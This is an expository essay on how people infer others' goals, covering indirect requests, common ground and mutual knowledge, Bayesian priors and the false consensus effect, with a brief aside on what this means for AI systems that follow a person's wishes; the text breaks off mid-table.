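# How People Understand Each Other's Goals: Common Ground, Shared Intentionality, Simulation and Projection

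## The problem of working out what someone wants

Mindreading is attributing goals, beliefs, preferences and other mental states to people. Psychologists usually call the ability theory of mind, and philosophers often call it folk psychology. In a typical case from *Theory of Mind* (Wellman, 2024), a woman searches through her purse, and an onlooker thinks that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she believes it is in there. Much mindreading concerns small, everyday matters. *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* (Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues, 2023) examined about 41 hours of video of home and village life in eight cultures and found a request, or another signal that drew help, every 2.3 minutes on average. In most of those cultures, people who helped usually did so without speaking. The puzzle is how they understood what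 the other person wanted, usually from a short phrase or a gesture.

During an evening visit, the living-room window is open a little, and the guest asks the host, "Could you do something about that window?" The host shuts it quietly, because a child is asleep next door, and nobody mentions the window again.

The guest's question is literally about the host's abilities. The psychologist Herbert Clark (1979), in *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts*, points out that a bare "Yes, I can" is a poor answer to such a question, because whoever gives it has either missed the request or is being deliberately unhelpful. So the host has to recognise the request and then work out what it is for. The words give him very little help, since they include no verb for what should happen to the window. The guest may want it shut or opened wider. Perhaps it rattles, or the neighbours can see in and she would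 like the curtain drawn, or the latch is broken and she thinks he should finally call someone. By contrast, Ruytenbeek's *Indirect Speech Acts* uses the plain imperative "Open the window" as an example of a direct request: the window is closed, the speaker would like some fresh air, and only one reading is possible.

The host also gets things right that he could not have learned from the sentence alone. He shuts the window now rather than tomorrow, and he doesn't nail it shut. He assumes that the guest would rather put up with the draught for a few more seconds than have him slam the window and wake the child. She may not have had the child in mind when she spoke, or even known about the child. Yet if he had woken the child by banging the window, she would hardly have felt that he had done what she wanted. Clark describes the same dependence on unstated knowledge in a smaller case. A woman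 at dinner says "This soup needs salt" and means that her companion should pass the salt. For that to work, they may have to share the knowledge that they are at dinner, that she has just tasted the soup and that the salt is near him.

### Goals, intentions, preferences and values

"What someone wants" can mean several things. In *Understanding and sharing intentions*, Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) note that "goal" can refer either to a state of the world, such as an open box, or to the thing in a person's head that guides her towards that state. They use "goal" only for the second. On their account, an intention is a plan of action that someone chooses and commits to in pursuit of a goal, so it includes both the end and the means. The same movement can therefore be two different acts. A man cutting up a box, for example, may be opening it or making kindling.

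A goal can also be a means to a further goal. The guest wants the window shut to stop the draught, and she wants the draught to stop so that she can sit in comfort. If the window is jammed, her host can still help by fetching a blanket, but only if the host has understood that she is cold.

Tomasello and colleagues offer a test for what someone's goal includes. A child with new scissors approaches a closed box, but someone else opens it before she reaches it. She will be pleased if she only wanted the box open, but upset if she wanted to open it herself with the scissors. By the same test, the guest would presumably have been content if the wind had blown the window shut, so getting the host out of his chair was part of her intention but not her goal.

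A preference is a comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives the form "A prefers X to Y" and treats the evaluation as A's subjective one. The guest prefers the window shut to open. She also prefers that it be closed slowly and quietly rather than quickly and loudly, and the host needed to know this as much as the first preference.

Values are broader. The cross-cultural psychologist Schwartz (2022) describes them as beliefs tied to feelings. They refer to desirable goals that motivate action, serve as standards, and apply beyond particular actions and situations. A wish to have this window shut tonight is too specific to be a value, but consideration for people who are asleep is one, or at least part of one. The host used a value like this to decide how to carry out one particular request.

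### Three claims that people run together

Explanations of how the host manages this tend to mix three claims, each of which could be true without the others.

One way to work out what someone wants is to use one's own preferences as a guide. A host who feels a draught, or imagines feeling it from his guest's chair, may suppose that she wants what he would want. This is called projection, which means attributing one's own preferences, beliefs or values to others. The term doesn't imply a mistake. If people are mostly alike in some respect, what one person wants is decent evidence of what another wants.

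Projection is narrower than using one's own mind as a model of someone else's. *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997) gives the example of a chess player who works out her opponent's next move by imagining what she would decide in the opponent's place. She uses her own ability to make decisions, but reasons from the opponent's beliefs and goals. She would be projecting if she assumed that her opponent wanted her to win. According to simulation theory, using one's own mind in this way is central to mindreading. According to its rival, theory theory, people instead apply a body of general knowledge about how minds work.

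Another claim is that people use background they know to be shared. Common ground is what the people in an exchange take to be shared among them, and take each other to take as shared. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of two tennis players, who cannot play unless they assume that they share the rules, a perception of their surroundings and a commitment to the current game. The second half of the definition distinguishes common ground from projection. The host's liking for a cool room is not common ground merely because he has it, and it would not become so if the guest also liked cool rooms but neither knew the other's taste. The same applies to the sleeping child. If the host said at the door that the child had finally fallen asleep, the guest can count on a quiet closing without asking for it. If he said nothing, closing quietly is his own addition, based on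 a guess about what she would want if she knew.

The last claim is that the host wants to help and the guest expects him to. This motive is separate from the ability to read someone's wishes. The chess player reads her opponent in order to win, and a swindler needs to know what his victim wants. Tomasello and colleagues distinguish the ability to understand intentions from the motivation to share them, and they argue that the ability alone would not produce human collaboration. The motive to help may also indirectly affect how people work out each other's wishes. The guest could be vague because she trusted the host to look for a sensible interpretation and then act on it. Someone speaking to a hostile official would choose her words more carefully.

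The window case fits all of these claims, so it cannot show which is true. A host who goes by his own discomfort shuts the window, and so does a host who remembers that the guest complained of the cold on the way in. Other cases are needed to tell the claims apart. In one, the host always feels too warm but knows that this guest is always cold, so if he shuts the window, he acts against his own preference. In another, a visitor who arrived an hour ago from another country and shares no language with the host points at the window with a pained look. They have some common ground, since both are in the room and can see the window, but beyond that the host may have little to go on except what he would want himself. In either case, a host who is eager to help can still get it wrong and open the window wider when his guest is cold.

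### Priors and Bayes' rule

The host can never be certain. In Clark's view, someone who hears any request can only guess at the speaker's plans, and the guess is a matter of probability. Bayes' rule is the standard rule for how such a guess should change with evidence, and it is simplest in terms of odds.

A prior is the probability that someone gives to a hypothesis before seeing a particular piece of evidence. It can reflect earlier evidence, so what the host concluded an hour ago can serve as his prior now.

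Suppose he considers just two possibilities, that the guest wants the window shut and that she wants it open wider. The evening is cool, and he thinks that three out of four guests who made such a remark on such an evening would want it shut. His prior odds are 3 to 1. Then the guest pulls on her cardigan. He reckons that 40 per cent of guests who wanted the window shut would do that, against 5 per cent of guests who wanted more air. (All of these numbers are invented.) Dividing 40 by 5 gives 8, which is the likelihood ratio: the cardigan is eight times as probable if she wants the window shut. In odds form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

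posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Three times 8 is 24, so the odds are now 24 to 1 that she wants the window shut. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the two, which is 24/25, or 96 per cent. The inference depends only on how much more often guests who wanted the window shut would reach for a cardigan than other guests would, so it holds even though most of them would not reach for one.

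A second host, who finds the room stuffy, might start from odds of 1 to 3 that the guest wants the window shut. The cardigan multiplies his odds by the same factor, to 8 to 3, or about 73 per cent. Both hosts now think she wants the window shut, though the second should be a good deal less sure. Another sign, equally strong and independent of the cardigan given what she wants, would raise the odds to 192 to 1 for the first host and about 21 to 1 for the second. With plenty of evidence, their starting points make little difference. But without the cardigan, both hosts have only the guest's sentence to go on. If that sentence is about equally likely from someone who wants the window shut and from someone who wants it open wider, the likelihood ratio is about 1 and each host is left with his prior, so the first shuts the window and the second opens it wider.

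Everyday requests are often close to that second situation. Clark imagines a woman who wants to go to Grand Central Station. If she stops a stranger on a busy street, she has to spell out that she wants him to take her there, because he has no reason to expect the request. If she gets into a taxi, she can just say "Grand Central Station", because the driver already expects to take her somewhere and only needs to know where.

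The likelihoods also depend on assumptions. Clark gives the example of a caller who asks a restaurant whether it accepts credit cards, at a time when five kinds were in local use. If she owned only a Master Charge card, she would have asked about Master Charge, since that is the quickest way to learn what she needs. She asked about credit cards in general, so she probably owns all five. This inference is good only if callers choose their words efficiently to serve their own goals. The restaurateur should conclude much less from the question if the caller chose her words carelessly.

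Projection and common ground are two accounts of where the host gets his starting odds of 3 to 1, which Bayes' rule does not supply. On the first account, he gets them from his own comfort or discomfort, and on the second, from what he and the guest both know about the weather, the house and each other. The cooperative motive governs what he does once he has an answer.

### Representing a value and holding it

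Two hosts could have eased that latch into place for different reasons. One cares whether the child sleeps. The other does not, but he knows that the guest would mind if the child woke, and he wants her good opinion. Both represent the value, meaning that they can say what someone cares about, but only the first holds it, meaning that it moves him. A person can accurately list a stranger's values without feeling anything about them. Schwartz's description of values fits held values because it emphasizes feeling and motivation.

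During the evening, nobody could tell the two hosts apart. Their behavior would differ once the guest had gone home and there was nobody left to impress, or if keeping quiet meant giving up something the indifferent host cares about more than her opinion. The indifferent host may well be the more accurate mindreader, because he is less tempted to assume that everybody cares as much as he does. People can also hold a value without being able to state it, as when they lower their voices outside a bedroom door without ever having put the reason into words.

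In people, though, knowing what others value may be hard to separate from holding those values. If people work out what others value by consulting their own values, someone who held none of the usual values would also be bad at representing them. If they rely instead on general knowledge about other people, a cold but well-informed observer could do as well as a warm one. The distinction therefore depends partly on how much people rely on their own values to understand others, which is a question for experiment.

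This problem also matters for artificial intelligence. If an AI system can work out what one person wants only by using values that most people share, such as not waking sleeping children, then building a system that follows one person may be no easier than building one that learns human values in general. If the system does need those values, it is also unclear whether it would have to hold them or only represent them.

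## Common ground as mutual knowledge, 1967–1981

Once the host has told his guest that the child is asleep, each of them knows it and knows that the other knows. Around 1970, several philosophers concluded that the guest can leave the child unmentioned only if the host also knows that she knows that he knows, and so on without end.

In *Common Ground* (2002), the philosopher Robert Stalnaker traces the phrase "common ground" to lectures Paul Grice gave in 1967. Grice wrote that certain propositions have "common ground status" but did not define the term. He needed the idea because of his theory of meaning, which says that a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to have an effect on her audience, and intends the effect to come about because the audience recognises her intention. For example, a guest may want her host to shut the window because he sees that she is asking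 him to. Her plan is reasonable only if they share some background and each counts on the other to use it.

The economist Thomas Schelling reached a similar point through problems of coordination. Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall (1981), in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, quote a puzzle of his from 1960 in which two people have to meet in New York City, but nobody has told them where and they cannot communicate. Each should go where he expects the other to go, but the other's choice depends on where he expects the first to go, and so on. David Lewis took up such puzzles in *Convention* (1969). If two friends keep meeting at the lost-and-found booth of Grand Central Station, meeting there can become their convention, provided that each expects the other to go there and to expect the same of him. Lewis argued that a language is partly a system of such conventions.

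Lewis called the state that the friends need common knowledge. Stephen Schiffer, in 1972, called it mutual knowledge and spelled it out for two people, A and B, and a proposition p:

1. A knows that p, and B knows that p.
2. A knows that B knows that p, and B knows that A knows that p.
3. A knows that B knows that A knows that p, and B knows that A knows that B knows that p.

If E(p) stands for "everyone in the group knows that p", then common knowledge of p is E(p), E(E(p)), E(E(E(p))), and so on without end. Schiffer was repairing Grice's theory, which other philosophers had already patched after finding counterexamples. He showed that a definition with only finitely many steps would always allow a new counterexample.

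A case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) illustrates the gap between the first line and the rest. Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message in a separate email. Both men know she is coming, but neither knows that the other knows. If she had addressed one email to both of them, her visit would have been common ground.

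### How a public event creates common knowledge

Nobody can work through an endless list, so Lewis looked for something finite that would support all of it at once. On his account, p is common knowledge in a group if there is some state of affairs S, which he called a basis, that meets three conditions:

1. Everyone has reason to believe that S holds.
2. S indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that S holds.
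3. S indicates to everyone that p.

"Indicates" here means "gives reason to believe". The middle condition makes the event public. Betty's separate emails don't meet it, because Fred's copy gives him no reason to think that Barney has one.

Clark and Marshall adapt an example from Schiffer. Ann and Bob sit at a table with a candle between them, and each can see the other looking at it. Ann knows that the candle is there. She assumes that Bob is looking at the same time, is paying attention, and would draw the same conclusions she would in his place. So she concludes that he knows about the candle. But then Bob should also have concluded that she knows about it. Having worked this out, Ann knows that he knows that she knows. By the same assumption, Bob also reaches each new conclusion she does, which lets her take another step.

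She could carry on like this indefinitely, but she doesn't need to. Lewis called the series "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning". (His proof that the three conditions generate the whole series had gaps, which later logicians have filled in several ways.) In Stalnaker's example, two Californians are in a room one evening when the lights go out. It immediately becomes common belief between them that the power has failed. If they already took it for granted that the clocks stop in a power cut, it also becomes common belief that the clocks have stopped.

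Ann's reasoning depends on her assuming that Bob's mind works like hers. Clark (1996) makes this more explicit in *Common ground*, a chapter of his book *Using Language*. He and his son are examining a conch shell on a beach, and he describes his son's awareness of the scene as an exact analogue of his own. So even in the theory of shared knowledge, people use themselves as a guide to others. They assume that others notice and reason as they do, but nothing in the candle example requires Ann to assume that Bob likes what she likes.

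### Stalnaker's model of conversation

Stalnaker used common ground to describe how the information in a conversation changes as people talk. In "Assertion" (1978), he represented common ground with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. The common ground is a set of propositions, and the context set contains every possible world in which all of them are true. An assertion is a proposal to remove from the context set the worlds in which what the speaker asserts is false.

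If the only open questions between the host and his guest are whether the child is asleep and whether the guest is cold, there are four possible worlds.

| World | Child | Guest | After "She's finally asleep" | After "I'm cold" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | asleep | cold | stays | stays |
| 2 | asleep | not cold | stays | removed |
| 3 | awake | cold | removed | removed |
| 4 | awake | not cold | removed | removed |

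At the start, the context set contains all four worlds. The host says that the child is asleep and his guest accepts it, which removes worlds 3 and 4, where the child is awake. Her remark that she is cold then removes world 2, where she is not. If the host had said nothing about the child, the same remark would have removed both 2 and 4, so which worlds an assertion removes depends on what is already common ground.

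The host could also reject the proposal by replying that she can't possibly be cold in that coat. World 2 would then stay, although it would still be common ground that she had said she was cold. A remark can also add information that it doesn't assert. In another of Stalnaker's examples, Alice says that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob may not have known that Alice has a sister, but people normally talk that way only when they take this for granted, so he can adjust and take it for granted too. Lewis named this adjustment accommodation.

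The model leaves out much that matters for understanding wishes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a set of worlds does not show whether anybody shares it openly. Fred and Barney could have the same set whether Betty emailed them separately or together. The model also fits assertions better than other uses of language. If Barney's promise to mow the lawn only removes the worlds in which he doesn't, it is no different from a prediction. Requests raise the same difficulty, and some later theorists have added a separate "to-do list" that commands change.

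The context set also contains no probabilities. Removing a world gives it a probability of zero, but the remaining worlds are not ranked. Before the guest says she is cold, worlds 1 and 2 are both open, and the host cannot get his prior from the model.

### The film at the Roxy

The psychologists Clark and Marshall wanted to know how speakers could possibly meet the philosophers' standard. In their example, a cinema called the Roxy is holding a Marx Brothers festival, and Ann asks Bob, "Have you ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight?" She means *Monkey Business*, and Clark and Marshall asked what she has to know before she can expect him to think of the right film.

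Ann has to know that *Monkey Business* is on, but that isn't enough. Suppose she and Bob read the early edition of the newspaper together, and it listed *A Day at the Races*. Then only Ann sees a correction in the late edition. When she asks her question, Bob will think of *A Day at the Races*. So Ann must also know that Bob knows which film is on.

Now suppose that Bob saw the correction first and circled it in red. Ann finds the paper later and sees his circle, but he has no way of knowing that she has. Both know the right film, and Ann knows that Bob knows. But he still believes that she is going by the early edition, so he will probably think she means *A Day at the Races*. To expect him to understand her, she must therefore know that Bob knows that she knows.

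In the next version, Ann marks the correction in blue pencil and then watches, unseen, as Bob finds her mark. He now knows that she knows about the correction. But he thinks she believes he is still relying on the early edition, so he may suppose she expects him to think of the wrong film. Clark and Marshall then add a mirror to make the shared knowledge fail one level later. Bob has circled the correction in red, and he sees Ann notice both the correction and his circle. Ann sees in the mirror that he is watching, but he doesn't realise that she has seen him.

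The procedure for building these cases can be repeated indefinitely. For everything Ann must know about Bob, he must know the corresponding thing about her, and she must be sure that he does. Clark and Marshall derive a paradox from four assumptions: Ann ordinarily tries to refer to things successfully; to do so, she must make sure that every condition on an infinite list holds; each check takes some time; and she chooses her words in a few seconds. The two assumptions about time are hard to give up, so one of the first two must be rejected.

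The examples become less convincing as they get more complicated. When only Ann has seen the correction, Bob will almost certainly think of the wrong film. In the mirror case, he knows which film is on and knows that Ann knows, so he might well answer about *Monkey Business* without hesitation. Clark and Marshall claim only that Ann would not be justified in counting on him to do so.

Speakers could check the first few levels and stop. Errors would be rare, because if the fourth condition holds, the later ones very probably do too. Clark and Marshall doubt that people normally do this. Anything more complex than the fourth condition, they write, "can be obliterated by one glass of decent sherry". They also cite a 1970 study in which no more than half of the twelve-year-olds could describe cartoons of one person thinking about another's thoughts about the first, although children of six to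 eight often use phrases like "the dog" appropriately. They admit that this evidence is weak, because describing such thoughts aloud is harder than having them. Even the first four levels involve 30 separate propositions for two people and 340 for four, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

Their best argument is that if Ann remembers reading the correction together with Bob, she gains nothing by checking the levels separately. She does not already hold the belief that Bob knows that she knows which film is on. She would have to infer it, and her best evidence would be that memory, which supports all the other levels too.

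### Copresence

Clark and Marshall therefore hold that Ann aims at full mutual knowledge but doesn't check each condition. Instead, she looks for a basis in Lewis's sense, typically an occasion when she, Bob and the thing in question were openly present together. Clark and Marshall call this copresence. The weaker her evidence of copresence, the more she has to assume.

| Basis | Example | What Ann has to assume |
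|---|---|---|
| Physical copresence | She and Bob are looking at a candle | They are looking at the same time, he is attending, and he is rational; if he is not looking yet, he can find it; if they looked earlier, he can recall it |
| Linguistic copresence | "I bought a candle yesterday" | As above for hearing the words, and he understands them |
| Indirect copresence | "…but the wick had broken off" | As above, and he associates candles with wicks |
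| Community membership | The date of American independence | She and Bob mutually know that they belong to the same community, and everyone in it knows the fact |

Clark and Marshall find some support for this in grammar. People point at what is physically present and say "that candle", use pronouns for what someone has just mentioned, and use proper names for what a whole community knows. Ann can say "That candle is beautiful" about the candle on the table, but it would be odd to say "That price is high" if there is no price tag. This suggests that a speaker's choice of words depends on the kind of basis she has, though it is only indirect evidence of how she chooses them. But when Clark and Marshall gave people puzzles like the Roxy stories, their answers looked more like level-by-level reasoning, and they had more trouble as the stories grew more complicated, so people can evidently reason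 that way when a puzzle requires it.

### The objection from endless levels

Critics such as Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson continued to object that a speaker and hearer would have to perform an infinite series of checks to tell mutual knowledge from knowledge they merely share. This objection doesn't apply to Lewis's account or to Clark and Marshall's, because both set finite conditions.

A harder version of the objection is that if common ground is an infinite set of beliefs, two people who share any must have infinitely many beliefs, however they came by them. Schiffer replied that most knowledge is implicit. For example, an Oxford don who has never considered whether his grandmother was married to Mussolini still knows that she wasn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the don would say so at once if asked, whereas nobody would readily claim to know something at the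 76th level. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish instead defined mutual belief with only three levels, though they allowed that spies might go higher.

Lewis's own account seems to hold up best because, despite the name "common knowledge", his conditions concern *reasons* to believe, a detail that many of his readers missed. A person can have reason to believe endlessly many things without believing them. She will form the first few levels of belief if she has the capacity and some occasion to do so, but not the rest. On this reading, the endless structure is in the situation, and people's minds contain only a small part of it.

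Clark also prefers to define common ground by its basis. He imagines leaving his son a note saying that he will be home at six, while his son leaves him a note about the same thing. His son never reads the first note, and Clark never receives the second. Each believes that they mutually believe Clark will be home at six, but neither is justified. A definition that mentions only their beliefs cannot show what went wrong.

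### Belief, acceptance and commitment

Knowledge is also too demanding because nobody can know something false, yet Fred and Barney can converse perfectly well on the assumption that Napoleon was Greek. Stalnaker therefore begins with common belief, which has the same endless structure as common knowledge, with "believes" in place of "knows". An individual speaker presupposes whatever she believes to be common belief, and she may be mistaken about it.

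Requiring belief can also be too strict. Stalnaker (1973), in *Presuppositions*, had already defined presupposing as being disposed to act as if one took something for granted and assumed that the audience recognised this. He allowed that both sides might go along with something they knew was false for the sake of the conversation. He later called this broader attitude acceptance. If a host and guest both find the soup dreadful but agree throughout dinner that it is delicious, then on this definition it is common ground that the soup is delicious. A host who took this for the guest's real opinion would wrongly think she wanted more.

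Other philosophers define common ground by what people owe each other. Their standard example is the promise, which is awkward for the possible-worlds model. Similarly, someone who gets into a taxi commits herself to telling the driver where she wants to go and paying him, and he commits himself to taking her there, whatever either of them privately thinks. This view explains well why the passenger can complain if the driver goes somewhere else, but it explains less about how he could work out which entrance of the station she would prefer.

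### Communities and acquaintances

Clark and Marshall mostly used the term "mutual knowledge". A year later, Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, used "common ground" to cover mutual knowledge, beliefs and suppositions. Clark's 1996 chapter divides common ground into personal and communal. Personal common ground comes from what particular people have seen, done or said together. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same cultural community, such as New Zealanders, ophthalmologists or baseball fans. He compares the memory needed for personal common ground to a diary, and for communal common ground to an encyclopedia with a chapter for each community.

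Personal common ground distinguishes friends from strangers. Clark imagines a spy who has learned as much about Ann as Ann's friend Ben knows. The spy is still not Ann's friend, because none of this knowledge is common ground between them. The spy could predict what Ann wants as well as Ben could, but Ann could not rely on that knowledge to leave anything unsaid when talking to the spy.

People have to infer what they share with a stranger from signs of the communities the stranger belongs to. In one study that Clark describes, a student in Boston asked passers-by for directions to a nearby department store. When he asked in a local accent, they gave brief directions. They gave longer directions with more landmarks when he added that he was from out of town, or just asked in a rural Missouri accent.

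Clark counts values, along with beliefs, skills and conventions, among the things that members of a community take for granted in one another. He also distinguishes insiders from outsiders. Two lovers of classical music, as insiders, can take the details of the music as common ground. When Clark, an outsider, meets a New Zealander, they can take it as common ground that she knows the name of her prime minister, though he doesn't. An outsider can likewise recognize a value without holding it. A host who drinks wine and sees nothing wrong with it can take it as common ground with an observant Muslim guest that she will not want any, and pour her something else.

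An outsider tends to know few details, however. He may know that a community has rules about food without knowing what they are, though he then at least knows to ask. Clark also thinks that some things insiders share, such as how it feels to belong to a minority or to be a born-again Christian, can be known only through experience. If understanding a value requires the feelings that go with it, an outsider may state the value correctly but misjudge how it applies in an unfamiliar case, though Clark gives no test of this.

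Membership in a community is also an imperfect guide to what a particular person cares about. Clark mentions that Americans take for granted that people wear dark clothes to funerals. Every mourner may know the norm, and know that the others know it, even if none of them would mind a yellow dress. Clark also says that personality traits are no use for establishing communal common ground. A host can learn that a certain guest is always cold only from the guest herself or from someone who knows her.

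The widest community is all adult human beings. Clark says that when he meets an adult from anywhere in the world, he assumes as common ground that they think alike about many things. For example, he assumes that both will notice a loud noise and that both know objects fall. He accepts that he may be wrong, but the assumption lets him get started. The host whose visitor shares no language with him is in this position, and he must have learned much of what he takes to be common to all people from being a person himself.

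People seem to use themselves as a guide within smaller communities too. Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss showed students at Columbia University pictures of fifteen public figures and asked how many of their fellow students could identify each one. The estimates closely tracked the share of students who could actually name each person, with a correlation of 0.95. But the students who recognised General Alexander Haig, about half of the group, thought him much more recognisable than the other half did. Clark regards using oneself as a guide as sensible on the whole, since an American who knows how many senators there are can treat herself as a sample of one when guessing whether another American knows it.

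## The false consensus effect and whether it is an error, 1977–1994

Social psychologists had studied how people use themselves as a guide to what others choose and like long before Clark defended the practice, and the early ones assumed it was irrational. In 1931, Katz and Allport noticed that students who admitted to more cheating in an exam expected more cheating from other students.

*The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) gave the pattern its name. The effect is that people who make a choice estimate that it is more common than people who reject it do. Neither group has to think it is in the majority. A man who walks a tightrope between two skyscrapers knows that few people would join him, but Ross and colleagues would expect him to think it less odd than other people do.

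### Four stories and a sandwich board

In their first study, 320 Stanford undergraduates each read one of four stories. In one, a man outside a supermarket asks whether you like shopping there, and you praise the meat and the prices. He then reveals that a crew has filmed you and asks you to sign a release so that the supermarket can use the film in a commercial. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would sign, then said what they would do themselves.

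| Story | Choice | Share who made it | Their estimate of that share | Estimate by those who rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket | Sign the release | 66% | 75.6% | 57.3% |
| Term paper | Write it alone, not in a group | 80% | 67.4% | 45.9% |
| Speeding ticket | Pay the fine, not contest it | 46% | 71.8% | 51.7% |
| Space programme | Vote for a cutback | 40% | 47.9% | 39.0% |
| Average | | 58% | 65.7% | 48.5% |

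The effect appeared in all four stories, with an average gap of about 17 percentage points. But most of those who would refuse to sign did not think they were typical, since on average they expected 57 per cent of their peers to sign. Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári define the effect in *False Consensus Effect* as overestimating how many people share one's views, and the term-paper story fits that definition only in part. The 20 per cent who wanted group papers thought 54 per cent would agree with them, but the 80 per cent who wanted to write alone thought only 67 per cent would, so the majority underestimated their support.

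Another 80 students described themselves on 34 usable items and estimated how other college students would answer. On 32 of the items, as predicted, students who gave an answer thought it was more common than did students who gave the other answer, though the difference was often small. Students who preferred brown bread estimated that 52.5 per cent of students shared that preference, while those who preferred white bread estimated that 37.4 per cent preferred brown. Estimates of how many students preferred the city or the country were almost the same whichever the student preferred.

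Ross and colleagues then tested a real decision. They asked 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent", and promised them course credit whether or not they agreed. The 48 who agreed estimated that 62 per cent of students would do so, and the 32 who refused estimated 33 per cent. Another 104 students only read about the request, and their estimates were almost the same, at 61 and 30 per cent.

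After deciding, each student in the real experiment judged two supposed earlier participants, one who had worn the board and one who had refused. The students read a short, invented list of each person's likes and dislikes, then rated each person on eight traits. Ross and colleagues measured how far the ratings departed from "average" in either direction. On the whole, people gave more extreme ratings to someone whose choice differed from their own. Students who had refused gave the wearer a combined score of 140 and the other refuser 107. Students who had agreed scored the two about equally, at 120 and 125. The four stories produced a similar pattern, most clearly those about the supermarket and the term paper.

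This would follow from the students' estimates. A student who thinks nearly everyone would refuse learns little about a person from a refusal, but will look for an explanation if the person agrees. When Ross and colleagues adjusted for these estimates, the students' own choices no longer had a significant effect on their trait ratings in the sandwich-board studies or in two of the four stories.

### Possible causes and later replications

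Ross and colleagues suggested several causes. People mostly know others like themselves, their own choice comes to mind more easily than the alternative, and they may want to see it as normal. They also fill in details that a description leaves out. Students who imagine a friendly man outside the supermarket will be readier to sign, and to expect others to sign, than students who imagine a pushy one. Both predictions may be right for the situation each student imagined. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) supports this explanation with experiments that found larger effects on items that left more room for interpretation.

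In 1985, Mullen and colleagues combined 115 hypothesis tests from 23 studies. Zubrod and colleagues report that the false consensus effect was highly significant and moderate in size. It tended to be larger when people had few choices to make and estimated what others would do before stating their own choice. The larger effect with that order is evidence against the idea that people adjust their estimates to make a choice they have already declared look normal.

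The basic finding has held up. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 published psychology findings, testing each in about half of its 125 samples, which had 15,305 participants in total. Only 15 of the findings produced a significant effect in the original direction. The false consensus effect was among the 15, according to the replication records of FORRT, a project that promotes reproducible research. Zubrod and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on the effect in politics, in which Steiner and co-authors found that people who overestimate support for their political preferences are more likely to hold populist attitudes and distrust political elites.

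However, the wording of the question can change the effect. Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2013), in *False Consensus About False Consensus*, asked 104 people about ten characteristics, such as smoking and belief in God. Some participants estimated how many people had a characteristic, some estimated how many lacked it, and some estimated both. Certain combinations of questions reversed the effect for several characteristics.

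Their explanation is that people think through their acquaintances and forget some of them. Suppose half of everyone's acquaintances smoke, and people recall 80 per cent of whichever group the question mentions. Smokers asked what share of people smoke will say 40 per cent. Non-smokers asked what share do not smoke will also say 40 per cent, which implies that 60 per cent smoke. Smokers then seem to think smoking *less* common than non-smokers do, although both groups know the same proportion of smokers and forget at the same rate. Researchers' two most common question formats both tend to show false consensus, which may have made the effect look more robust than it is.

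### The Bayesian reply

If two groups give different estimates of the same percentage, at least one must be wrong. This is a large part of why psychologists considered the effect an error in reasoning. In 1989, Robyn Dawes replied that people can reason soundly and reach different answers if they start from different evidence, and that each person's own choice is a piece of evidence nobody else starts with.

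*The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) sets out his argument with an urn of 100 chips, each red or blue. If every mixture, from no blue chips to 100, is equally likely (a uniform prior), each of the 101 possible mixtures has a probability of just under 1 per cent, and the best estimate of the blue share is 50 per cent.

Now someone draws a single chip, and it is blue. By Bayes' rule, mixtures with many blue chips become more probable and mixtures with few become less so. The mixture with 80 blue chips rises from 0.99 to 1.58 per cent, the one with 20 falls to 0.40 per cent, and the one with none is ruled out. The average blue share, weighted by these new probabilities, is about 67 per cent. For a large population the whole calculation reduces to a short formula, in which *n* is the number of draws and *k* the number of blue chips:

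best estimate = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

One blue chip gives 2/3, and one red chip gives 1/3.

A student who would sign the release has, in effect, drawn one blue chip from the urn of Stanford students. If she knows nothing else about them, she should estimate that two thirds would sign, and a student who would refuse should estimate one third. Their estimates should therefore differ by 33 points. The actual gap was about half that in the four stories and 29 points in the sandwich-board study, so by this standard the students projected too little. Dawes (1999) added that anyone can infer something about a group from a single member, and that psychologists call this inference a false consensus effect when that member is oneself.

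The weak point is the uniform prior, under which a campus where nobody would sign is as likely as one where half the students would. Most students know more about each other than that. If a student already knows what three randomly chosen others would do, her own choice is one of four observations. By the same formula, it should move her estimate by 1/6, or about 17 points, which is the average gap in the four stories. If she knew about twenty others, her own choice should move it by only about 4 points. So the same gap can be too small, correct or far too large, depending on what she already knew.

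A person's own choice sometimes deserves more weight than the uniform prior gives it, because the more alike people are, the more one person's choice can reveal about the rest. In a country where almost everyone drives on the same side of the road, one driver's habit is nearly conclusive evidence of which side that is.

Projection can also be judged by whether it improves predictions. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, examined the standard assumption that people predict others badly because they rely too heavily on themselves. Krueger and Clement draw on his work to argue that projecting usually helps, because most people's answers agree with the majority more often than not. They imagine four actors, two liked by 70 per cent of cinema-goers and two liked by only 30 per cent. If people's tastes for the four are independent, 65 per cent of cinema-goers have tastes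 that correlate positively with the actors' popularity, and only 8 per cent have tastes that correlate negatively.

This suggests when someone should project more or less. If the actors she likes are 20 points more popular than the actors she dislikes, but her estimates differ by only 10, projecting more would make her more accurate. If her estimates differ by 40, projecting less would.

### Separating justified from excessive projection

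Krueger and Clement measured the excess by testing whether people's *errors* follow their own tastes. In their example, a woman likes actors A, B and C and dislikes D. She might estimate the actors' popularity in two ways.

| Actor | True popularity | Her taste | Bolder estimate | Error | Milder estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | likes | 80% | +10 | 60% | −10 |
| B | 70% | likes | 80% | +10 | 60% | −10 |
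| C | 30% | likes | 80% | +50 | 60% | +30 |
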